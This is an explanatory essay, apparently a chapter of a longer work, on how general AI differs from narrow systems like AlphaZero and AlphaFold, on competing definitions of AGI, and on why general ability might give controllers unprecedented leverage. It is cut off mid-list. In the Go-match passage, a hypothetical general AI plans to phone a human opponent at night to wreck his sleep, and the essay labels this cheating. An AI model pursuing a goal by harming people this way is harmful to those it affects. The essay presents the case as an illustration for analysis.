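# From narrow to general AI: why general intelligence could bring unprecedented economic and physical leverage

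## What narrow and general AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do mental work, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Most AI systems to date have each done one kind of work, and researchers call them narrow AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, would be a single system able to do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive tasks that humans can.

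General AI was the field's early ambition. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. That did not happen, and by the 1990s most researchers had turned to limited problems such as speech recognition, where they could show results and sell products. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 while writing about fully automated military production, and it spread after about 2002 as a name for the older goal. Several companies, including OpenAI, now state it as their goal. If one system could do almost any mental work, whoever ran it might gain more control over production, research and machinery than any earlier tool has given anyone. Whether that follows is disputed, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from the word "general".

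### Three systems and an unfamiliar task

A simple way to see the difference is to take a system that does its own work well and hand it something else.

Stockfish is a chess program whose 2016 version won that year's championship for chess engines. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked. The program scored each position by features that experts had written by hand, such as pawn structure and king safety, and it searched about 70 million positions a second for the line of play with the best score. It cannot play Go, because it has no way to read the board and its features do not apply to a game without pawns or kings. A programmer could rework parts of the search for Go, but Stockfish could not make those changes itself.

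Silver and his team, at the AI company DeepMind, wanted to get rid of the handwritten knowledge. Their program AlphaZero started from random play, knew only the rules, and improved by playing against itself. With the same network design and nearly the same settings, it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, and the finished version did not lose a game to Stockfish in a 100-game match. The learning method was general, at least across three board games, but each system it produced was narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and Plaat (2020), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

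AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional structures. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes the sequence of a chain, together with similar sequences from related proteins, and predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen. In a blind test in 2020, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best method. It also did well on proteins that resembled no known structure, so it generalises widely within its domain.

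AlphaFold cannot do tasks outside that domain. One protein in the blind test binds a zinc ion, and AlphaFold placed the parts of the protein around the zinc correctly, but the 2021 version could not output the zinc itself. It also had no way to take written questions, so a user could not ask it which drug might block the protein or how to word a grant application.

The third system is a current AI agent. Its core is a large language model, a network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Developers give the model tools, such as a web browser and a way to run code, and the agent works through many steps towards a goal that the user describes in ordinary words. It will attempt tasks involving a chess position, a protein sequence or a tenancy contract, though it may do them poorly.

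A general system may do a task poorly, as happened in late 2025 when researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, let language models write most of the prose of a policy study. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models quickly surveyed a large literature and turned outlines into drafts, but also cited papers that did not exist, got years wrong and confused distinct concepts. People set the direction, checked every reference and steered the many rounds of revision. Newer models have since replaced the ones used, so the error rate is out of date, but the study still illustrates a difference in how general and narrow systems fail. A language model can finish a policy study with mistakes that a careless reader would miss, whereas Stockfish, a chess program, cannot even start a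 game of Go.

Nobody built those models specifically to write policy studies, but their training text almost certainly contained many of them. A model can be competent at many tasks because it was trained on many, or because it can learn new ones. The difference shows only on tasks that its training did not cover.

### Task, domain, generality, transfer

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A domain is a field, such as chess, structural biology or contract law, whose tasks share subject matter and rules. Narrow AI is a system that is competent only in the task or domain its developers built or trained it for.

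Generality is the breadth of tasks and domains in which a system can perform or learn to perform. It comes in degrees, and the term does not specify how much breadth is enough for AGI. Sarma and colleagues treat AGI as a family of related concepts without a single threshold. Their own version is a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. This differs slightly from the definition given at the start because it counts only what a system already does, not what it could learn, and only work that somebody pays for. Researchers have also proposed more formal definitions and measures, and these do not all classify the same systems as AGI.

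Transfer means using what was learned in one domain to perform or learn faster in another. A chess player who takes up shogi already understands the idea of attacking two pieces at once. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned shogi from random play, without using anything its chess network had learned. Transfer matters for the economic argument because a system capable of it needs less new data and engineering for each further task.

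Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, which is different from how well it does them. AlphaZero plays chess far above human level, but its range is very narrow. A ten-year-old child can do an enormous range of things, though nearly any paid task would be done better by a professional. Some definitions deliberately combine the two measures. "High-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of AI researchers, means a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a sensible standard for an employer, who would have little use for a system that does everything badly. But combining the measures means that two people can disagree about whether AGI is near because one is thinking of breadth and the other of quality.

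The definition of AGI does not require a system to be conscious. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a machine that really has a mind, but other writers use the same phrase for AGI, which has caused confusion. A program that can keep a company's accounts can take over a bookkeeper's tasks whether or not it has experiences, though whether it does may matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it.

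The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far better than humans at almost everything that interests us. A superintelligence would therefore be general, but a general system could be only about as good as an ordinary office worker in every area. Many people expect general AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because a general system could work on improving AI. They may be right, but this is a prediction and should not be treated as part of the definition of "general".

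### Names for what AI does to society

Some writers prefer to leave these questions aside and to name advanced AI for its consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since become Coefficient Giving. Because the definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one that a system can meet in any of these ways:

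- It could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology, and that technology then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon might be.

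A system that met the second condition would be close to AGI, but one that met the third might be quite narrow. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *Transformative AI* says that AGI and superintelligence refer to what a system can do, while transformative AI refers to its effects. Consultants and politicians call all sorts of things transformative, so the scale of the change is easy to miss. Open Philanthropy published a separate note just to stress how much larger a change it meant.

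In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) tried to resolve this looseness by defining three levels of change, all of which no motivated group could in practice reverse. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one sector as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which Karnofsky calls simply "transformative". Karnofsky's usage is more common in debates about AGI.

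Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so it is true by definition that it would transform society. Testing whether a system with general ability would have those effects requires a term like AGI that describes ability alone. Such a system might not have them if, for example, it cost ten times a human wage to run, which is presumably why Karnofsky included a condition about cost in his definition.

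Economists have an older term, general-purpose technology, and it invites a misunderstanding. In the definition that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt, this is a technology that starts with much room for improvement and eventually comes to have wide use, many different uses and many spillover effects, that is, consequences in sectors other than its own. Steam power and electricity are the standard cases. (The usual abbreviation is GPT, which has no connection with the GPT in the names of OpenAI's models.)

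"General-purpose" here describes how people use the technology. Electricity lights streets and drives lathes because engineers designed a lamp for one and a motor for the other. A system with general cognitive ability would do some of that adapting on its own. Either kind of generality can occur without the other. An AGI kept in one laboratory would not be a general-purpose technology, since hardly anyone would be using it. Narrow systems for tasks such as translation, image recognition and fraud detection could together spread through the whole economy. Widespread business use of AI is therefore evidence for the economist's claim, but it does not show that any of the systems is general.

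### Leverage and controllers

Leverage is how much an actor can change the world per unit of its own effort and of other people's cooperation. A farmer with a combine harvester has more leverage than one with a scythe because she harvests far more grain in a day and no longer has to persuade twenty neighbours to help, though she still needs someone to sell her diesel. The need for cooperation is easy to overlook, but it matters more politically than the effort, because reapers can ask for better pay or stay at home. Economic leverage is over production, income and investment, while physical leverage is over matter, such as machines, infrastructure, factories, laboratories and weapons.

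A controller is whoever decides what a system works on. When a shop rents a delivery van, the rental firm owns it and a driver steers it, but the shop's dispatcher is the controller because they decide which parcels it carries. The controller of an AI system may be its developer, a state, a customer, or the system itself if human control fails. Parties can also share control, as when a customer chooses the task within limits set by the developer.

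### The argument in five steps

With these terms the case that general AI would bring unprecedented leverage runs as follows.

1. Developers build a system with general ability.
2. Because the system is software, its controller can run many copies at once. Each copy is a digital worker, doing the work of one person, and the size of the workforce depends on the supply of computers.
3. The digital workers take over the last tasks that needed people, including research. As long as production cannot do without some human task, that task limits total output. Once no such task is left, growth can speed up, and research on AI can improve the workers themselves.
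4. The work reaches the physical world, through robots, factories and laboratories, and through people who act on a system's instructions.
5. The resulting leverage concentrates in the hands of the controllers, who need the cooperation of far fewer workers, soldiers and officials than owners and rulers did before.

Each step can fail separately. AI systems may stay jagged, excelling at some tasks and failing at others that people find easier, and so never become general. If they do become general, the copies may be too expensive to run in large numbers. A large digital workforce may still be held up by a few tasks that only people can do, or that the law reserves for people. Even if software can do every office job, physical progress may be slow because factories take years to build and experiments can't be rushed. And even if every step succeeds, competition or taxation may spread the gains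 so widely that no controller ends up with much more power than the rest.

The success of an early step also doesn't tell us when later ones will happen. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably changes society. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its release. Software can spread much faster than electric motors did, but the number of users is weak evidence of how much more those users produce.

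The steps are also not independent, since automated research would presumably help with robotics too. If they were, and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the whole argument would hold about one time in three. Some of the outcome could also arrive without the first step. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that AI-driven surveillance and swarms of armed drones could irreversibly change policing, state power and war using techniques that already existed when they wrote, none of which required a general system.

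## Ways to define and measure generality

The argument starts with developers building a system with general ability, but researchers disagree on how to tell whether they have done so. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorted prominent definitions of AGI by what each one measures, then checked which ones support the common claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on learning or on a full profile of human abilities did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without data on whether AI was replacing workers. One person did all the sorting and scoring, so another reader might place some definitions differently. Still, applying the definitions to AlphaZero, AlphaFold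 and a language-model agent makes the disagreement easy to see.

### Reward across all possible environments

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted a measure that would work for a fly, a person or a program, so they boiled down a long list of psychologists' definitions to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned that phrase into a formula:

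Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. It could be a game, a puzzle or a job, and the rewards define the goal.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.
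- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed universal computer.
- Σ is a sum over E, the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The measure should, on average,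 reward an agent for expecting simple patterns.

Nobody can compute Υ, mainly because of K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run on without giving an answer, and there is no general method for determining which will ever stop. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that more computing can bring an estimate closer without ever settling the exact value.

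The score also depends on the choice of universal computer, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This choice can reverse the ranking of two agents, and Legg and Hutter had no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging decisions across many environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor, because nothing guarantees that the environments an agent will actually meet have short descriptions.

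Legg and Hutter could rank a specialist even without exact values. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does superbly in one environment with a small weight and poorly everywhere else, so it ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. A trained AlphaZero network and AlphaFold rank low for the same reason. AlphaZero's learning method would do better than any of its networks because it can master several games, though somebody has to supply the rules of each. A language-model agent can attempt almost any environment that someone can write out as text, so it presumably ranks far above AlphaZero and AlphaFold. Legg and Hutter thought that humans might not score especially well, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

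The weights make universal intelligence a poor guide to economic effects. An accountant's work would take a very long program to describe, so it gets almost no weight in the sum. Two agents could have nearly the same universal intelligence even if only one could do any paid job.

### Efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging a system's intelligence by its skill. Developers can give a system skill without giving it general ability, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by training it on unlimited data. Chess skill is evidence of intelligence in a person, who must have used some general ability to learn the game, but not in a program that engineers built for chess.

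Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are whatever a developer or evolution built in before learning began. Experience is the data or practice since then, and the difficulty of generalising reflects how far new situations differ from old ones. The formal definition uses the same mathematics of program length as Legg and Hutter's K. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required. If two systems start with equal knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, but one needs a hundred practice rounds and the other a million, the first is more intelligent.

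Chollet also described a scale of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every position does not generalise, because it faces no new situations. An image classifier that recognises cats in new photographs generalises locally, within one known task. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would generalise broadly. Systems at the top of the scale can handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract similarities with anything they have encountered. Chollet reserves "generality" for doing this across the range of human experience. He admits that this is general only in a limited sense, and he does not think that an AI able to handle every possible task is a reasonable goal.

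AlphaZero used no human games, but it played millions against itself, far more than a person could play in a lifetime, and each trained network could play only one game. AlphaFold can predict the structures of proteins unlike any whose structure is known, but these are new examples of a single task, and its designers built much knowledge about proteins into the network. The language-model agent is harder to assess because it has trained on so much text that success at a familiar task is weak evidence of efficient learning. Testers need tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and Chollet designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles, for this purpose.

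*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is everything people mean by the word. Legg and Hutter had already chosen to leave the amount of computation out of their definition. They wrote that if a rat could solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They did want fast learning from data to count, so their view is closer to Chollet's than the two formulas suggest.

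### The range of human abilities

Psychologists have been cataloguing human mental abilities for over a century, and some definitions of AGI use the catalogue as a checklist. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. Its checklist comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The checklist has ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models as follows.

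| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

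AlphaZero and AlphaFold would score close to zero because they cannot take most of the tests. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5, so its total is out of date, but the row of zeros for storing memories still shows a problem with the scoring. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions can be generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Equal weighting deducts only ten points for this failure. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the simple average because it lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Under the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), GPT-5 would get zero.

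Another difficulty is that the reasons these tests were valid for people may not apply to machines. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that intelligence tests rely on the assumption that the person taking them is not a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering test questions. A machine could be such a bundle and be nearly useless at anything else. Chollet would exclude reading and writing, because they are learned skills, and would test the ability to acquire new skills.

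The checklist is also incomplete, partly by design. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and his co-authors drew on a list that includes touch, smell and the control of movement, but left out six of its physical or sensory abilities. A system could therefore score 100 per cent without being able to pick up a cup. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind argue that existing tests also miss parts of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with human performance, and they propose their own taxonomy.

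### Levels of generality

A scale is more informative than a single pass mark of 100 per cent. In 2023 Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed levels of AGI that rate performance and generality separately. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so how general a system is depends on the target. A language-model agent may be very general if the target is the performance of an unskilled beginner, but rather narrow if it is that of a leading specialist.

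*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the performance thresholds for general AI. A "competent" general system would match the median skilled adult on most tasks. An "expert" system would reach the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system would outperform everyone. The general systems of about 2024 were only "emerging", one level below competent. Among narrow systems, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was a virtuoso, while AlphaZero and AlphaFold are superhuman because they outperform every human at their tasks.

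That column has only one neighbour, labelled "general", so a system of middling range fits neither well. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column for systems that handle varied tasks in several domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead grade generality by itself, in five levels. A graded scale suits the three test cases better, because AlphaZero and AlphaFold belong near the bottom and the agent well above them, and nobody has to decide whether the agent counts as general.

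### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares this with Google's definition, which requires parity with humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's, which refers to all tasks. None of the three makes clear whether the human benchmark is an average person or the best in the field.

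Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a more concrete version, the Economic Turing Test. An agent does a job and passes if the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is a machine. Mann would call AI transformative once it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, according to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end with AGI, so both companies had a financial stake in when it was declared. Profit is an odd test of generality, because a popular narrow product might earn $100 billion while a general system that its owner gave away would earn nothing.

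The main objection to all economic definitions is that market value is not a cognitive property. What people pay for depends on wages, laws, tastes and AI itself. If machines translate documents for almost nothing, translation may become a smaller part of the economy. The same system would then do a smaller share of economically valuable work, though its abilities had not changed. Economic definitions also exclude unpaid work, so looking after an elderly parent counts only if someone is paid to do it.

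AlphaZero does hardly any paid work, while AlphaFold does part of what structural biologists are paid to do. An agent can attempt a large share of office tasks, but test scores aren't enough to show whether it outperforms people at most of them. That requires evidence that employers give it the work and are satisfied with the result. One advantage of economic definitions over Υ and puzzles such as ARC is that they concern tasks somebody wants done.

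### Is any intelligence general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, propose dropping the term AGI. They argue that humans are specialists in what their ancestors needed to survive, and think they are general only because they cannot see their blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write, and bats navigate by echo, which people do badly.

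Part of their case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that no learning or search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For example, suppose a system has seen the digits 0 and 0 and must guess the next, which can only be 0 or 1. If all sequences are equally likely, every guessing rule is right half the time. Longer sequences don't help, because for each one that continues a pattern there is another that breaks it. To do better than chance, a system has to assume something about the problems it will face, and that assumption will hurt it on other problems.

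Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over endless tasks has almost none left for each. Training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at them, when the tasks compete for the network's capacity. They cite AlphaFold to show how much a system can gain from concentrating on one domain. AlphaZero, which uses a separate network for each game, also fits their view.

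They then require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and find that each of the main definitions fails at least one requirement. One requires strong ability in every computable environment, which is not feasible. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because they call a limited range of abilities "general". OpenAI's definition is not measurable because it would require tests on an ever-growing list of tasks.

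Legg and Hutter had answered the no-free-lunch objection in 2007. The theorem holds only if one gives equal weight to all possible worlds, and their measure does not. One can reject their weights and still accept the reply, because the real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. The same physics holds in a shipyard and a kitchen, and the same arithmetic works for invoices and orbits. A learner that expects such regularities will beat chance at many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share structure, so the practical question is how much structure useful tasks have in common.

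Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that no real brain has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right that the fraction is tiny, but this matters less than they suggest. A hash function, for example, turns a text into a short scrambled code. Recovering the text from the code is practically impossible for any mind that fits in the universe. Yet whoever chose the text can write a one-line program that prints it, and that program will beat the greatest general intelligence at this one problem. So no intelligence is perfectly general. It is still remarkable that people with much the same brains as their Stone Age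 ancestors learned calculus and built spacecraft, which no other ape has come close to doing. Most of the problems people can't solve are like the hash function, and nobody needs them solved. But some, such as predicting protein shapes, are worth solving, and for those the case for specialists is much stronger.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as a goal in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to surpass humans at anything humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. The proposal is close to Chollet's, as they acknowledge, but it doesn't use his human benchmarks, and they leave open what counts as useful. It is also a more demanding goal than AGI, since a system that could learn every human task would easily count as general AI. The remaining disputes are over the name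 and whether the best design is one large model or many specialists that work together. The design matters to whoever controls the system if people have to build each specialist. If the system can produce new specialists on demand, the controller has general ability at their disposal with either design.

### The definition that matters for leverage

The leverage an AI system gives its controller depends on how many people the controller still needs. Controllers now rely on other people for many cognitive tasks, so the useful definition of generality is the share of those tasks that the system can do, or learn to do in the time available, well enough and cheaply enough to use.

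This is closest to OpenAI's definition, but it weights tasks by how much an institution depends on them, which wages measure poorly. A government may pay its payroll clerks modestly and still be unable to function for a month without them. Averages can also hide dependence. If a company can automate 99 of the 100 tasks it cannot do without, it still needs somebody for the last one, and that person can still refuse. GPT-5's zero for storing memories is therefore more serious than a loss of ten points suggests, at least where no outside database can fill the gap.

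Chollet's measure matters for tasks a system has to learn. Many jobs involve work that nobody has written down, and new tasks keep appearing. If a system needs a million examples of each task, its controller will depend on a different set of workers, the engineers and the people who collect the examples. Where many examples already exist, slow learning matters much less, because a developer pays for the training once and every copy then has the skill.

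By this standard, AlphaZero does almost nothing to reduce its controller's dependence on other people. AlphaFold can save a laboratory months of work on a protein, but scientists still choose the protein, design the drug and run the trial. An agent might do some of the work in each of these steps, to the extent that it is reliable. Even with a perfect score on Hendrycks's ten abilities, its controller would still need a person or another machine to do the physical lab work.

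## Whether general ability differs in kind from many narrow abilities

If controllers only care how many necessary tasks machines can do for them, they may not need a general system. A company could buy one program to read contracts, another to keep the accounts, another to answer the phone, and so on until it had a program for every task. People who expect general AI to have much larger effects than earlier software usually believe such a collection would still lack something. They argue from four premises: different tasks share underlying problems, a system that solves those problems gains many skills together, it can plan across several domains at once, and the number of usable plans grows much faster than the number of domains.

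### Shared problems

Commanding a ship and forging a sword both require a person to break a long job into stages and correct each action while it is under way. The brain may well use much the same machinery for both, though someone who knew nothing about brains would have no reason to suspect this. Different kinds of office work also share problems. Tax advisers and structural engineers couldn't do each other's jobs without retraining, but every day both have to work out what a vague request means, decide which facts matter and notice when an answer can't be right.

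People disagree about how much different tasks have in common. Anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one, but skill at noughts and crosses does not help with recognising cats. Most pairs of useful tasks fall somewhere between these extremes, and people can underestimate or overestimate the overlap. They easily see that ships differ from swords but can miss the mental work involved in making both. Some experts overestimated the overlap when they predicted that a program would need general intelligence to beat the best Go players, which AlphaGo did without it.

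If useful tasks overlap a good deal, a system that solves the shared problems should improve at many tasks together and learn new ones without anyone redesigning it. Bees build honeycombs and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans can also do astrophysics, which didn't help their ancestors survive, so the ability must come from something that evolved for other purposes. This kind of generality doesn't guarantee immediate competence. A physicist who has never studied law would draft a bad contract, but she could learn to draft a good one with the brain she already has. Researchers can measure whether today's AI models gain skills together in this way, an effect called transfer.

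### The Go match and the phone call

AlphaGo makes plans, in the sense that it chooses moves likely to lead to a won position, but its plans contain only legal moves on a Go board. Suppose that somebody gives a general system the goal of making one particular board, in a real room, end in a win against a human champion. The final position of that board depends on much more than the rules of Go. It depends on how well the champion thinks, which depends on how well he slept, which depends on whether his phone rang at three in the morning. A system that could learn about any domain might reason as follows:

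1. The opponent is a human, and will be easier to beat if he plays badly.
2. Humans play badly when they are tired.
3. Sleeping humans wake up to answer the phone.
4. Some internet services place phone calls, and the system can use the internet.

A general system preparing to play a Go champion could improve its chances by phoning the champion during the night before the match to disrupt their sleep. AlphaGo would never find this plan, however strong it became at Go, because its model of the world includes board positions but not telephones. The plan requires knowledge of telephones, sleep and Go, so a system that knew nothing about one of them would miss it. The plan is also cheating, so anyone who only wants a good game has a reason to prefer AlphaGo.

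The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of domains. Ten domains form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), 120 groups of three (10 × 9 × 8 / 6), and 1,013 groups of two or more in total. Ten specialists who never exchange anything can use none of these combinations. An eleventh domain adds 10 pairs and 45 groups of three, and roughly doubles the total.

This arithmetic counts combinations of domains, and most of them are probably worthless. It is hard to think of a plan that needs chess, tax law and protein structure. A few combinations are very valuable. A new drug needs chemistry, medicine and statistics, and a railway needs engineering, finance and law. But teams already exploit those combinations. A hospital combines dozens of specialities, and no doctor in it has mastered them all. The arithmetic therefore shows that somebody or something has to connect the domains, but not that it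 must be a single mind, as its users sometimes want to conclude.

Shared structure, breadth and planning all come in degrees. The nearest thing to a difference in kind is whether a system can work in a domain nobody prepared it for. If it can't, engineers have to prepare it for each new one.

### Humans, chimpanzees and culture

The human species is the usual evidence that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects. Humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains roughly three times as large, but chimpanzees have nothing close to a space programme. Humans also surpass them in mathematics, metalwork, medicine and law, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had produced a separate improvement for each. Those who give general intelligence a central role infer that a fairly small set of changes made all these abilities possible together.

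One objection is that no human could build a spacecraft alone either. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is a leading defender of the view that humans owe their success mainly to culture, which accumulates over generations until people inherit tools and methods that none of them could have invented. On this view, the comparison with chimpanzees overstates the role of the individual brain, because human achievements depend on the work of thousands of generations.

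In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans differ from apes in general intelligence or in special skills for learning from each other. They reasoned that if humans have more general intelligence, young children should outdo apes by about the same degree on every kind of mental task. If humans have instead evolved special social skills, children who have not yet been to school should be ahead on social tasks and about level on physical ones. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans at sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved. The social tasks involved learning from others, communicating, and working out what someone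 could see or was trying to do.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Adding quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |

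The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones, as the cultural hypothesis predicts. The largest gap was in learning from a demonstration. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, which provides some further support because it shows that social skill can vary separately from other abilities.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge another reading of their results. The children did better than the apes on the three physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting. Humans may therefore be special in how they grasp hidden causes in general, including the thoughts behind other people's actions, which would be a more general ability than a social one. Humans also designed and ran all the tests, and a different set might have given different results. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average,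 while the children were two and a half, so the children's scores would not have shown a general ability that develops later.

Even if the cultural hypothesis is right, it weakens the argument less than it first seems to, because the capacity to absorb culture is itself a general ability. A child who can learn from a demonstration can learn to tie a knot, and later to do long division and chemistry. The same capacity lets a learner enter domains for which evolution did not prepare it. The hypothesis is a stronger objection to the belief that one clever mind, working alone, would soon match a civilisation, since people had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone invented writing.

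An AI system would not have to repeat that wait, because developers train language models on the written record. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes such models as a computational form of the "cultural ratchet", psychologist Michael Tomasello's term for the way each generation keeps what earlier ones learned. But a model that can only draw on the record is less powerful than one that can also add to it, and humanity's advantage over chimpanzees came from doing both.

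### Comprehensive AI services

The most detailed case for doing without a single general system comes from Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He calls his alternative comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. AI systems already provide separate services such as translation and speech recognition. Developing a new one is also a set of tasks, including:

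- interpreting what a client wants and asking for clarification;
- suggesting a design, then building and testing it;
- monitoring the finished system, collecting feedback and upgrading it.

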